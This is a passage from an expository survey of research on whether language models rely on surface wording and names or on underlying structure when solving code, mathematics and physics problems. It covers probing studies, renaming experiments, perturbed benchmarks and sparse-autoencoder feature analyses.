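A finer test comes from the psychology of programming. Sajaniemi described eleven roles that variables play in programs, and when professional programmers sorted variables on cards, their groups were consistent with these roles. In Soloway and colleagues' averaging programs, for example, the count is a "stepper" because it moves through predictable values, and the sum is a "gatherer" because it accumulates values from the data.

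*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters represent these roles. The table adapts one of its examples, in which a line inside a loop handles the latest result.

| Line | What the variable does |
|---|---|
| `total += result` | Gatherer: adds up the results |
| `idx += result` | Gatherer, though the name suggests a position in a list |
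| `total = result` | Most-recent holder: keeps only the latest result |

The first two lines use different names but have the same role. The first and third look almost the same, but removing one character changes the role.

The researchers trained probes to recognize each role. They tested the probes on 4,238 pairs of variables, one with the role and one without, matched for language and for surface features such as name length. In all five models, the probes scored a variable with the role higher than one without it about 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the variables neutral names lowered this figure by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points on a smaller set, so the probes depended little on the variable's own name, although other names and comments stayed in place.

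The results for near-misses were more mixed. Vasson and colleagues used 1,698 edits, checked by language models, that removed a variable's role. The probes scored the original above the edited version 81% to 88% of the time, compared with 75% for a classifier that used only the text. But in yes-or-no classification, the probes still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables. Removing the plus sign from `total += result` lowered the score, but usually not enough to change the classification. The probes evidently also relied on the rest of the code, which still looked like code that adds something up.

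The results also depend on which token the probes read. In `total = result`, a model that reads from left to right reaches `total` before the part that determines its role. At `total`, in one of the layers tested, the probes ranked the original above the edit only 50–59% of the time. When the researchers inserted another mention of the variable after the line, this rose to 86–92%.

Asking models directly worked less well than using probes. Given a definition of the role and eight examples, Gemma 3 27B correctly judged whether a variable had that role 72% of the time, and Gemma 3 12B did so 66% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The probes again had an advantage, because they were trained on thousands of examples.

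It is also unclear whether the models use these representations to write code. The researchers removed features associated with a role from Gemma 3 12B while it solved programming tasks. The role disappeared from the program in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of those programs passed their tests. Removing random features produced working programs without the role about as often, within the uncertainty of the results.

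### How much renaming hurts

Hidden states can represent what a program does even if the model's answers depend on the names in the code. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested how names affect answers by renaming everything in two collections of code. ClassEval contains practical code with descriptive names, typically about eight characters long, while LiveCodeBench contains programming contest solutions with names typically about two characters long. Four models summarized the code, and GPT-4o graded the summaries out of 100.

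| Model | ClassEval: original → renamed | LiveCodeBench: original → renamed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 → 58.7 | 73.4 → 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 → 66.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

The ClassEval scores are for summaries of whole classes, which are bundles of related routines. One class implemented the game Minesweeper. With the original names, GPT-4o described the game and how to win it. After renaming, it described grid updates line by line and never mentioned a game. Renaming hurt summaries of contest code much less, probably because the original names revealed little about what the code did.

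Le and colleagues also had the models work out what a program prints, which depends only on what the code does. They replaced the names in 37 complex programs from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench in four ways. The table gives the average drop in accuracy across the four models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Replacement names | ClassEval (percentage points) | LiveCodeBench (percentage points) |
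|---|---|---|
| Placeholders, such as `var1` | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Strings of look-alike characters | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| Misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a sum | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Le and colleagues take the drops as evidence that models rely on what names mean. If that were the whole explanation, misleading names should do the most harm, but they did the least on LiveCodeBench, and look-alike names did the most in both collections. Look-alike names don't point to a wrong answer, but they make variables easy to confuse, which would also make the code harder for a person to trace by hand. The samples are also small, and a 4-point drop on 37 programs is about one and a half programs.

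Memory probably accounts for some of the drop, as familiar names seem to help some models recall an answer they have seen before. The researchers gave the LiveCodeBench programs new inputs and counted how often a model answered with the output for the old input. GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike names and twice with misleading ones. Llama 4 Maverick did so 9, 5 and 3 times, and DeepSeek V3 never did.

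Names can also lead a model to use a particular method. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a routine called `binomialCoefficient`, where a model used the well-known formula instead of tracing the code. The answer is right as long as the routine actually computes the binomial coefficient.

### When names point to another program

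Shen and colleagues tested mismatched names by giving one routine the names from another. They compared this with using the original names and with using placeholders. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

| Task | Original | Placeholders | Another routine's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a description fits the code | 88.3% | 79.7% | 67.9% |
| Choose between the two routines' descriptions | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |
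| Complete a half-written routine | 88.2% | 83.9% | 73.2% |
| Identify the type of a variable | 82.6% | 79.5% | 84.9% |

In the second task, one description matches the code's function and the other matches its names, so surface and structure point to different answers, as in some items of Mestre and colleagues' physics test. GPT-4o-mini scored 76%, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 79% and Llama 3 70B 73%. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 52%, about the same as guessing.

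When placeholders replaced the descriptive names, the three stronger models stayed within half a point of their original scores. They could therefore tell what the code did without descriptive names when choosing between two descriptions, and most of their errors with the borrowed names occurred because those names misled them.

In the last task, the researchers renamed only one variable, whose type (such as a number or a list) was clear from the surrounding code. None of the three models they tested did significantly worse than with the original name. Names therefore seem to matter less when the nearby code makes the answer clear.

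Shen and colleagues changed a single name in a routine before asking for a summary. Changing the routine's own name harmed the summary more than changing a parameter or another variable, even though the routine's name usually appeared only once.

These models are much less capable than the best ones of late 2026, which may be better at working out what code does without relying on its names.

### Is it a mistake to use names?

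Names often contain information that isn't anywhere else in the code. A line that multiplies two numbers could calculate the area of a room or the cost of an order, and a reader can tell which only from the names. When Le and colleagues replaced the names in the Minesweeper program, they removed part of what a good summary should include, so a lower score after such renaming doesn't by itself show that a model misunderstood the code.

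The completion task has a similar problem. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a routine for measuring how far numbers lie from their mean was named `even_odd_count`, and GPT-3.5-turbo completed it by counting even and odd numbers. This completion failed the tests, but the model had no description of what the routine should do. A programmer might also have concluded that the name was right and the routine's first line was a bug.

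Trusting names can even be the best policy for a solver that sometimes misreads code. Suppose that names are accurate 99% of the time, the solver reads the code correctly 90% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. If the name and the reading conflict and one of them is right, the probability that it's the name is

(0.99 × 0.10) / (0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) ≈ 0.92

If the solver reads code correctly 99% of the time, the probability falls to 0.5, and a solver more accurate than that should trust its own reading. The same policy fails in an experiment where every name is misleading. It also fails on code written to deceive, which matters if a model is checking software for security flaws.

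Human experts use conventions in much the same way. When a program broke those conventions, the programmers in Soloway and colleagues' study usually filled in the wrong line. Shen and colleagues also cite evidence that descriptive names help programmers find certain defects faster. But neither Shen and colleagues nor Le and colleagues gave the renamed programs to people, so we can't tell from their results whether models depend on names more than programmers do.

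Shen and colleagues tried to make models less dependent on names. Warning the models that names might have changed, or showing them examples, recovered part of the lost performance. They also trained CodeT5, a small code model, to summarize code with placeholder names. Its score rose from 11.7 to 15.0 on code with misleading names but fell from 22.6 to 20.9 on ordinary code.

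## Do models fail when wording and structure come apart?

A solver that relies on surface features should make two kinds of mistakes. It should fail when the wording changes but the method stays the same, for example when the ramp in a problem with the question "How fast is the block moving at the bottom?" becomes a playground slide. It should also reuse the old method when a small change in wording requires a new one, for example by still giving the speed, 9.9 m/s, when the question about the block becomes "What is its acceleration?"

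Reusing the old method is stronger evidence that a solver has confused two problems than failing on new wording, which can happen for many reasons, including misreading. A solver who gives a speed when asked for an acceleration, for example, has almost certainly mistaken one problem for the other. Researchers can often work out in advance which wrong answer the old method would give, and then check for it.

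### Small edits that call for a new method

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on the same problems. Twelve doctoral students edited 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection in two ways. A simple edit changes something inessential, usually a number, so the original method still works. A hard edit also changes as little text as possible, but the original method no longer works. Both edits change the answer, so a model can't succeed by recalling the original one.

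Simple and hard edits were almost equally close to the original problems, as measured by an embedding model. The researchers used each edited problem to search for its original among all 279, then averaged 1 divided by the original's rank. The average was 0.995 for simple edits and 0.986 for hard ones, where 1 means that the original always came first.

The table gives accuracy for five of the 18 models, which reasoned step by step without tools.

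| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits than on the originals. These models are now old, and a brief search found no results on this test for models from 2026.

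The drop alone doesn't show that models reused the old method, because the hard edits were meant to require more skill. Some raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large to try every case. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to what they call memorization, in which a model applies a learned technique or assumption that no longer fits. If 40% held for all of o1-mini's errors on hard edits, memorization would account for about 9 of the 16 percentage points it lost. But with only 20 errors sampled, the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

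One of their pairs shows what such an error looks like.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ten people sit around a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. What is the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats? | 1/12 |
| Hard edit | The three now present in a specific order. What is the probability that the first and second presenters are neighbours, and the second and third are too? | 1/36 |

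In the original problem, 10 of the 120 possible trios sit in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. The edited version also requires the second presenter to be the one in the middle, which happens in a third of the possible orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as "all three sit together" and answered 1/12. When the researchers repeated the problem 20 times, the model was right half the time, and 30% of its wrong answers came from this mistake.

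The pair also shows that the two kinds of edit are not clearly distinct. The original count is still useful in the edited problem, which just needs one more step. In another example, o1-mini used a suitable method and found the right values of n, but it listed all of them, as the original problem required, when the edited problem required only the smallest.

Giving models the original problem with its solution helped nearly all of them on the simple edits. On the hard edits, it corrected many wrong answers but made many right ones wrong, so most models gained less than 5 points. A worked example with similar wording can therefore mislead a model that would otherwise have found the right method.

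### Familiar puzzles with a twist

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, looked for the same mistake in models trained to write long reasoning traces. They altered 84 competition problems and wrote 80 variants of well-known puzzles. One variant changes the rabbit-breeding puzzle behind the Fibonacci sequence by making the rabbits "permanently infertile". A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and produced the usual sequence.

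To separate this mistake from misreading, the researchers also calculated accuracy on only the attempts in which the model noted the altered condition early on. On this measure, QwQ-32B scored 49% on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without the training in long reasoning, scored 59%. On altered MATH problems, the scores were 48% and 56%. The margins of error are 6 to 8 points, so either difference could be due to chance, but long reasoning evidently didn't eliminate the mistake. Some of the puzzles are also questionable. One contains a description of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle followed by a statement that it isn't one, which a person might also take for a typo.

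Training can produce this rigidity and real skill at the same time. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, trained Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is who from what each person says. The researchers scored memorization as

memorization = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles still solved after a small change)

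A model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 45 of those 90 after a change scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. On training puzzles with eight people, scores reached about 0.5. Changing the logic of a statement lowered accuracy more than changing its language, which suggests that the models had learned more than the exact text. But when a puzzle redefined knights as liars, accuracy fell almost to zero.

The same training also improved accuracy on new puzzles, including puzzles with a different number of people. A model that fails on an altered training puzzle may therefore still have learned something general.

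### New wording, same method

Results vary widely for the other prediction, that models fail when the wording changes but the method stays the same. In *EngiBench* (2025), small changes to the wording or numbers of engineering problems lowered average accuracy from 82.9% to 81.5%. In *ABench-Physics* (2025), changing the constants in physics problems lowered accuracy by 22.5% on average. Both papers interpret the drop as evidence that models rely on surface patterns, but the 1.4-point drop in *EngiBench* is weak evidence for that.

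In physics, too, changing a constant can change how a problem must be solved. A block at rest on a 30° ramp starts to slide if the coefficient of static friction is 0.5 but stays still if it is 0.6, because the threshold is tan 30°, or about 0.58. A solver who learned to calculate the acceleration of the first block would need a different approach for the second, although only one digit has changed.

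*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to the text of AIME problems. Models handled word replacement fairly well, but distorted syntax and visual encodings harmed open models much more than word replacement did. Averaged over all 13 transformations, Nemotron-7B lost 53% and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking lost 47%. Most closed models held up, but Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%. A model has to decode distorted or encoded text before it can recognize the problem, so these drops are poor evidence about how it groups problems.

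Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried to separate the effect of renaming variables from the effect of changing a problem's setting. They took 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates, and made five versions of each. Four versions replace the variable names with descriptive, unrelated, misleading or garbled ones. The fifth changes the mathematical setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the proof. Across 18 models, renaming reduced accuracy slightly and changing the setting reduced it much more, even for the strongest models. The researchers conclude that the models' main remaining weakness is applying a plan in a new setting.

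Their own example suggests another explanation. The original asks for the shape of a buoy, made of a cylinder with a cone at each end, that has the greatest volume for a given surface area. In the new version there is one shorter cone. The plan is the same for both: write down the surface and volume, eliminate a variable, differentiate, and check the endpoints. But the original ends in a neat ratio of height to radius, 2/√5, while the new version ends in

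15t³ − 32t² + 96t − 128 = 0

where t is that ratio. The root is about 1.552, and the algebra on the way there is considerably messier. Hao and colleagues object that *MATH-Perturb*'s hard edits mix a change of method with a change in difficulty. Their own test seems to mix a change of setting with a change in difficulty.

They also gave models the beginning of an expert's solution. This helped the models solve many of the renamed problems they had failed, but few of the problems with a new setting. This could mean that the models kept losing track of the plan, or that they knew the plan but couldn't finish the calculation.

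### Does simpler wording restore accuracy?

If unfamiliar wording causes errors, familiar wording should fix some of them. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, tested this on five small open models and four collections of elementary word problems. For each problem a model got wrong, they found one with a similar sentence structure that it had got right. They then had a language model rewrite the failed problem in the style of the solved one, and gave the new version to the model that had failed. The table shows the results for GSM8K, with the last column calculated from the other two.

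| Model | Before | After | Share of errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-7B | 24.0% | 35.7% | 15% |
| Gemma-7B | 37.8% | 46.0% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 59.7% | 22% |
| LLaMA-8B | 75.4% | 83.3% | 32% |
| Qwen-7B | 84.5% | 88.9% | 28% |

The models still failed most of the problems after the rewriting, so wording was at most part of the cause. The gains may also be overstated, because the researchers rewrote only the problems that a model had failed, so its accuracy could not fall. For a fair comparison, they would also need to rewrite the problems that the model had solved and count how many it then got wrong.

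The rewriting may have made some problems easier as well as more familiar. One problem originally begins with Luke spending time at the beach and noticing something about his sandcastles. The rewritten version starts "Luke builds a sandcastle with 4 levels" and goes straight to how the levels are related, which leaves the model less to interpret.

Williamson and colleagues also found that failed problems in GSM8K had more complex sentences, by a score based on a theory of how people process grammar:

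score = I/D + S/n + D

D is the number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs. I is the number of these that stand between words that belong together grammatically, S is the largest number of grammatical expectations unresolved at once, and n is the length of the problem. D usually grows with length and makes up most of the score, although the researchers describe the score as independent of length. In "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", D is 5, while the one intervening word they point out adds 1/5. Failed problems may have scored higher simply because they were longer and took more steps.

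### Setting up a problem and calculating the answer

A model may also understand a problem correctly but get the final answer wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether models could set up the right expression and whether they could do the arithmetic. (CoT, or chain of thought, means reasoning step by step in writing.) The table shows how much written reasoning improved each skill, averaged over Llama-3-8B and three Qwen2.5 models.

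| Task | Example | Gain from written reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the whole problem | Weng earns $12 an hour. How much does she earn in 50 minutes? | 62.8 |
| Calculate | What is 12 × (50/60)? | 58.7 |
| Set up with numbers | Give the expression for Weng's pay | 17.6 |
| Set up with letters | The same, for $x an hour and y minutes | 6.7 |

Without written reasoning, the models got the setup of a problem right more often than the calculation. Cheng and colleagues argue that many failures on altered problems could therefore be arithmetic errors. This is plausible for models that have to answer immediately, but it explains less of the drop in *MATH-Perturb*, where the models could write out their calculations.

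The comparison also favours setting up a problem over calculating its answer. A model writes an expression such as 12 × (50/60) one token at a time, which gives it several steps of processing, but it has to produce the value of that expression straight away. Even so, the models often made mistakes in setting up. Without written reasoning, Llama-3-8B correctly set up 45.7% of the problems with letters, and Qwen2.5-32B correctly set up 76.8%.

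The researchers found signs of the same two stages inside Llama-3-8B. When they copied a hidden state from a problem about x − y into one about 5 + 3, the model's answer changed from 8 to 2. The model evidently represented the operation separately from the numbers. However, the stories in these simple problems signalled the operation with verbs such as "buys" and "eats", so the model could have chosen the operation from a keyword alone.

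Newer models still give different answers to different versions of a problem. In *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 85 algebra problems as a story, an equation and a description of the equation in words. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. The models first gave only a final answer, then, in a separate test, wrote a short program to calculate it. All five did better on some versions than on others, and writing a program didn't consistently narrow the gap.

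Their example shows why such gaps are hard to interpret. George rides out of town at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3, which takes six hours altogether. The story asks how far he went, and the matching equation is

x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6

The solution, about 15.7 miles, is the distance in one direction. A model that took "how far did he go" to mean the whole trip would answer 31.3 miles and get the story problem wrong, even though it could solve the equation. Even without this ambiguity, the story requires the model to set up the equation before solving it. *EngiBench* also found that models did better when the researchers rewrote problems in abstract mathematical form, with average accuracy reaching 89.4%.

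Requiring a program also introduced mistakes unrelated to mathematics. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures in that test came from breaking the rules for presenting the program.

### Estimating the effects of meaning and wording

An older study tried to measure a model's dependence on structure and on wording with the same scale. In *Beyond Surface Structure*, Han and colleagues defined the direct effect of deep structure as the change in a model's answers when the meaning of a question changes and its wording stays fixed. Nobody can make that change to a real question, because changing the meaning requires changing some words. In principle, one could subtract the effect of the wording:

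direct effect = total effect − indirect effect

The total effect comes from changing the meaning and the wording together, while the indirect effect comes from making the same wording change but keeping the meaning. The second change is impossible for "What is 50 times 20?", because the question would have to read "What is ___ times 20?" and still contain the 50.

Han and colleagues therefore used a close substitute. Their wording-only version blanks out a less important word near the number, as in "What ___ 50 times 20?" They began with questions that a model had answered correctly and calculated

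approximate direct effect = P(answer changes | meaning changed) − P(answer changes | only wording changed)

The second probability is their approximate indirect effect. If removing the number changes 90% of a model's answers and removing the other word changes 20%, the direct effect is 0.7 and the indirect effect is 0.2. A model that ignored the question would score 0 on both. For tasks without obvious key words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the questions instead.

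The researchers tested 12 models from the Llama, Mistral, GPT and Claude families, none newer than 2024, on five tasks in mathematics, logic and common sense. The direct effect was positive in most cases and rose with accuracy. For the GPT and Claude models, it was larger than the indirect effect. The open models were more sensitive to wording, though larger ones were less so. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-3-8B had a negative direct effect, but the effect improved after the model was trained on the task.

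These results are good evidence that the models' answers depended on more than incidental wording, but weak evidence about which method the models used, because the score counts any change of answer, even to a wrong one. A model that applied the old method to new numbers would usually give a new answer and get credit for deep structure. Blanking out a number also makes the question unanswerable, so a changed answer there mainly shows that the model had been using the number.

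### Word problems that need common sense

In some problems, the wording suggests a standard calculation that the situation rules out. Someone who cuts four planks of 2.5 metres into pieces of 1 metre gets 8 pieces, although 4 × 2.5 is 10, because the leftover half-metres can't be joined. Another classic problem has no solution. Students are told that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked for the captain's age. In the original French study, 78% of first- and second-graders gave a number anyway.

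Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, gave 287 word problems to five OpenAI models, five times each, and judged the answers by hand. GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 98% of the time on GSM8K and 80% on 39 classic problems, most of which need common sense or can't be solved. GPT-3.5 scored 83% and 51%. Even o3 calculated an answer to 29% of the nonsensical problems as if nothing were wrong.

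The conclusion in the paper's title is stronger than these results support. It relies partly on the argument that language models predict tokens and never build a picture of the situation. That would make it hard to explain why o3 took the situation into account on 85% of the problems that required it. The instructions may also have encouraged the models to calculate by telling them they were solving a mathematical word problem. Pupils, too, seem to calculate because they expect such problems to require it.

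### How well do frontier models do on unseen problems?

Today's best models solve much harder problems than any in these tests. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert without AI would need about a day or less for a typical one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly with web access and 46 without it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 46 correctly with or without web access. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions.

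Many of the problems adapt a published calculation, so they can test whether a model reuses the old method. One concerns a kind of black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, while the published version has five dimensions. A solver has to find or remember the published equations, adapt them to four dimensions, and solve them numerically. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Opus made a related mistake on another problem by taking the starting data from a paper when the question specified different data.

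Astra's score shows that the best model now rarely makes such mistakes on this kind of problem. Copying a published answer wouldn't have worked, because the contributors chose changes that made the new answer impossible to guess from the old one. Chandra and colleagues also note that AI agents have solved famous open problems that had no finished solution to copy, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

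It is less clear how Astra recognized which method to use. The technical terms in a question about black holes point to the relevant papers, so wording and structure agree. A model could use those terms to find the right calculation and then adapt it carefully, much as the physicists in Chi and colleagues' study guessed a principle early and then checked it. Testing whether Astra can find the method without those terms would require disguising the problems. The set also has no pairs of problems that are worded almost identically but need different methods, so it can't be used to measure how often a small edit would make Astra use the wrong one.

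### What a drop in accuracy leaves open

A model that does worse on altered problems may have relied on the wording, or the altered versions may be harder. Giving both versions to people would help tell these explanations apart.

The wrong answers are more informative. An answer of 1/12 to the edited question about presenters suggests a particular confusion, because an arithmetic slip would rarely produce it. Huang and colleagues counted how often a model's wrong answer to a hard edit was the correct answer to the original question. This was true of less than 10% of errors for 15 of the 18 models. The count misses cases in which the old method gives a new answer, so it is only a rough minimum for how often models reused the old method.

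A small drop in accuracy on altered problems can make a model seem to rely on structure more than it does. The model might do well because it saw similar problems in training, or because it recognizes the usual alterations. Puzzles such as the captain's age are so famous that a model may have learned the trick in training.

### Do errors follow from how a model groups problems internally?

The studies of solutions found that some models' internal activity clusters partly by approach, but this doesn't show that the clusters affect which problems a model gets wrong. A brief literature search found no study that used a model's internal grouping of mathematics or physics problems to predict its errors on them. The closest evidence is Lee and colleagues' finding that when a model chose the wrong story as an analogy, its hidden states usually matched that story better than the correct one.

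Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, linked internal states to errors in mathematics, although they didn't study grouping. They changed the names in GSM8K problems or rewrote "$5" as "5 dollars". By their count, Mistral-7B solved the original but failed the altered version for 45% of the problems, Llama-3-8B for 34% and Qwen2.5-7B for 29%.

Those rates look suspiciously high. Mistral-7B's rate for changes in number format was 63%, so it must have solved at least 63% of those original problems. Williamson and colleagues found that a Mistral-7B model solved 48% of the problems in the same collection. The model versions and prompts may have differed, but some of the reported failures may also have come from how the researchers read the answers.

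To compare the two versions of a problem, Han, Rizk and Santosh translated the hidden state at each layer into a prediction of the next token. They then measured the gap between the two predictions at each layer and calculated the share of later layers at which it widened. This share was higher, on average, when the model failed. In a random pairing of a failed pair with a stable one, the failed pair has the higher share 68% of the time for Mistral, 59% for Llama and 56% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. The link is weak, and part of it is automatic, because two runs that end in different answers have to diverge somewhere.

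*MATH-Perturb* would be a good starting point for a study of grouping. Researchers could record a model's hidden states on each hard edit and check whether they are closer to those for the original problem or to those for other problems that need the new method. If grouping affects how the model solves problems, it should reuse the old method more often on edits whose hidden states are close to the original's. The study would have to control for the difficulty of the edits and would need more than 20 hand-checked errors per model.

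## Can a model's concepts and stated reasons be trusted to be about the principle?

The novice who put two momentum problems under "Conservation of Energy" used an expert's label but took it from the problems' wording. Chi and colleagues could catch the mistake because they knew which law each problem needed and which problems he had put under the label. A language model can make the same mistake in two places. A feature inside it may seem to stand for energy conservation but respond only to the word "energy". The model may also write "by conservation of energy" above a solution it reached some other way.

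### Features that respond to cue words

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find features for a property by comparing texts that have the property with texts that lack it, then keeping the features whose activity differs most. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined the features this method selects for "reasoning".

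Their reasoning texts were step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems and written-out reasoning about general questions. Their comparison texts came from a large collection of ordinary web text. They cut everything into pieces of 64 tokens, recorded each feature's highest activation in each piece, and calculated

d = (average on reasoning − average on ordinary text) / standard deviation

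The study kept the 100 features with the highest d for each combination of model, layer and reasoning texts. Their average d was between about 0.7 and 1.0, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

But the two kinds of text differ in much more than reasoning. Written-out reasoning is full of words such as "wait" and "let", and one of the two collections is entirely about mathematics. A feature that responds to those words or to mathematics would also get a high score.

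The researchers therefore listed the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and texts. That range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and it uses each feature's strongest response among several ways of inserting the tokens. A few words without any reasoning still had a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations) on 23% to 66% of the "reasoning features".

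Ma and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to 248 of the features that had passed. For each feature, it guessed which pattern the feature responds to, wrote ordinary text with that pattern, and paraphrased reasoning texts to remove it. An ordinary text counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if the activation fell below 5% of that level. None of the 248 features passed this test. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

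The striking score of 0 out of 248 may partly reflect how long Gemini could search. It had up to ten rounds per feature, and with that many it might find exceptions to almost anything. Running the same search on features whose meaning is undisputed, such as one for French text, would show how far the result is specific to reasoning. "Reasoning" is also a very broad category, and a feature for a single principle might do better.

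Ma and colleagues don't conclude that models lack internal states for reasoning. The information could be spread over many features, or one feature could respond to both a cue word and the reasoning that goes with it.

They also give a mathematical reason why a sparse autoencoder might favour cue words. Suppose the hidden state for a piece of reasoning has two parts, each of length 1. One is a cue that always points in the same direction. The other varies with how the reasoning is worded and is spread over 100 directions, so it typically measures about 0.1 in each. The sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every feature and sets any feature smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length, while the other part keeps about 1%.

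The argument depends on reasoning being spread out in this way. If a principle had its own direction, like the principle number in the spring and ramp vectors, it would be as easy to keep as a cue is.

### When a harmless word switches features off

If a principle is spread over several features, researchers could look at the whole set of active features instead of a single one. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested how stable such sets are. They recorded which features were active on the word "shovel" in a sentence like "This is a shovel", then added the adjective "yellow" before it. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the original features to stay active, along with a few new ones for "yellow".

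The researchers calculated the share of features that disappeared:

lost share = features active before but not after / features active before

If 50 features are active on "shovel" and 20 of them are inactive on the same word in "yellow shovel", the lost share is 40%. Across 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, the share was typically between 20% and 60%, and it rose with the number of adjectives. The pattern was similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

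This doesn't necessarily mean the model lost track of the shovel. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used them. The measure is also all-or-nothing, so a barely active feature counts as much as a strongly active one. Some of the lost features may never have been about shovels. For instance, a feature for "the word right after *a*" should switch off when "yellow" comes in between.

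Bolik and colleagues changed only adjectives, so we don't know how many features would survive a new cover story. But given their result, if a spring problem and a ramp problem that both need energy conservation shared only 60% of their active features, the mismatch could come from changing a few words. To learn whether the features reflect the principle, we would have to compare that overlap with the overlap between problems that have the same cover story but need different principles.

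### Four tests for a concept of a principle

Suppose a researcher finds a feature, or a direction in the hidden states, and labels it "energy conservation". It should pass four tests:

1. It stays active when the cover story changes.
2. It becomes inactive when the principle changes.
3. It is inactive when only the keywords are present.
4. Strengthening or weakening it changes how the model solves the problem.

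The first three are close to the criteria that Ma and colleagues set for a reasoning feature. The table applies them to a real concept of energy conservation and to two features that could be mistaken for it, one that detects the word "energy" and one that detects questions starting with "How". The first two rows use the spring and ramp problems. The last row uses the question "How much energy does a 60-watt lamp use in two hours?", which requires only multiplication.

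| Test | Real concept | Detects "energy" | Detects "How" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Spring energy problem, then ramp energy problem | Active in both | Inactive in both | Active in both |
| 2. Ramp problem asking for speed, then for acceleration | Active, then inactive | Inactive in both | Active, then inactive |
| 3. Lamp question | Inactive | Active | Active |

The "How" detector passes the first two tests perfectly because both energy problems ask "How far" or "How fast", while both force problems ask "What is". A set of problems that crosses objects with principles can still contain an accidental cue like this. The third test reveals the cue, as would rewording the "How fast" question as "What is its speed at the bottom?"

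In the fourth test, the researcher has to read the model's equations, because the answer alone may not reveal a change of method. A model with a weakened energy concept could solve the ramp problem using forces instead and still get the right speed.

Boosting a feature can also change a model's words without changing its method. Ma and colleagues point out that boosting a feature for "wait" would make a model write "wait" more often, which might lead it to check its work even if the feature has nothing to do with checking. A drop in accuracy doesn't prove much either. When they boosted the top feature in Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on a graduate-level science test fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, but a large enough disturbance in any direction could do that. A fair test would include random changes of the same size.

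A model may still have the principle even if a feature fails the first test. Like the physics major who split force problems by object, a model could have one feature for energy in springs and another for energy on ramps, and still use the right equations for both.

### Right labels for the wrong reasons

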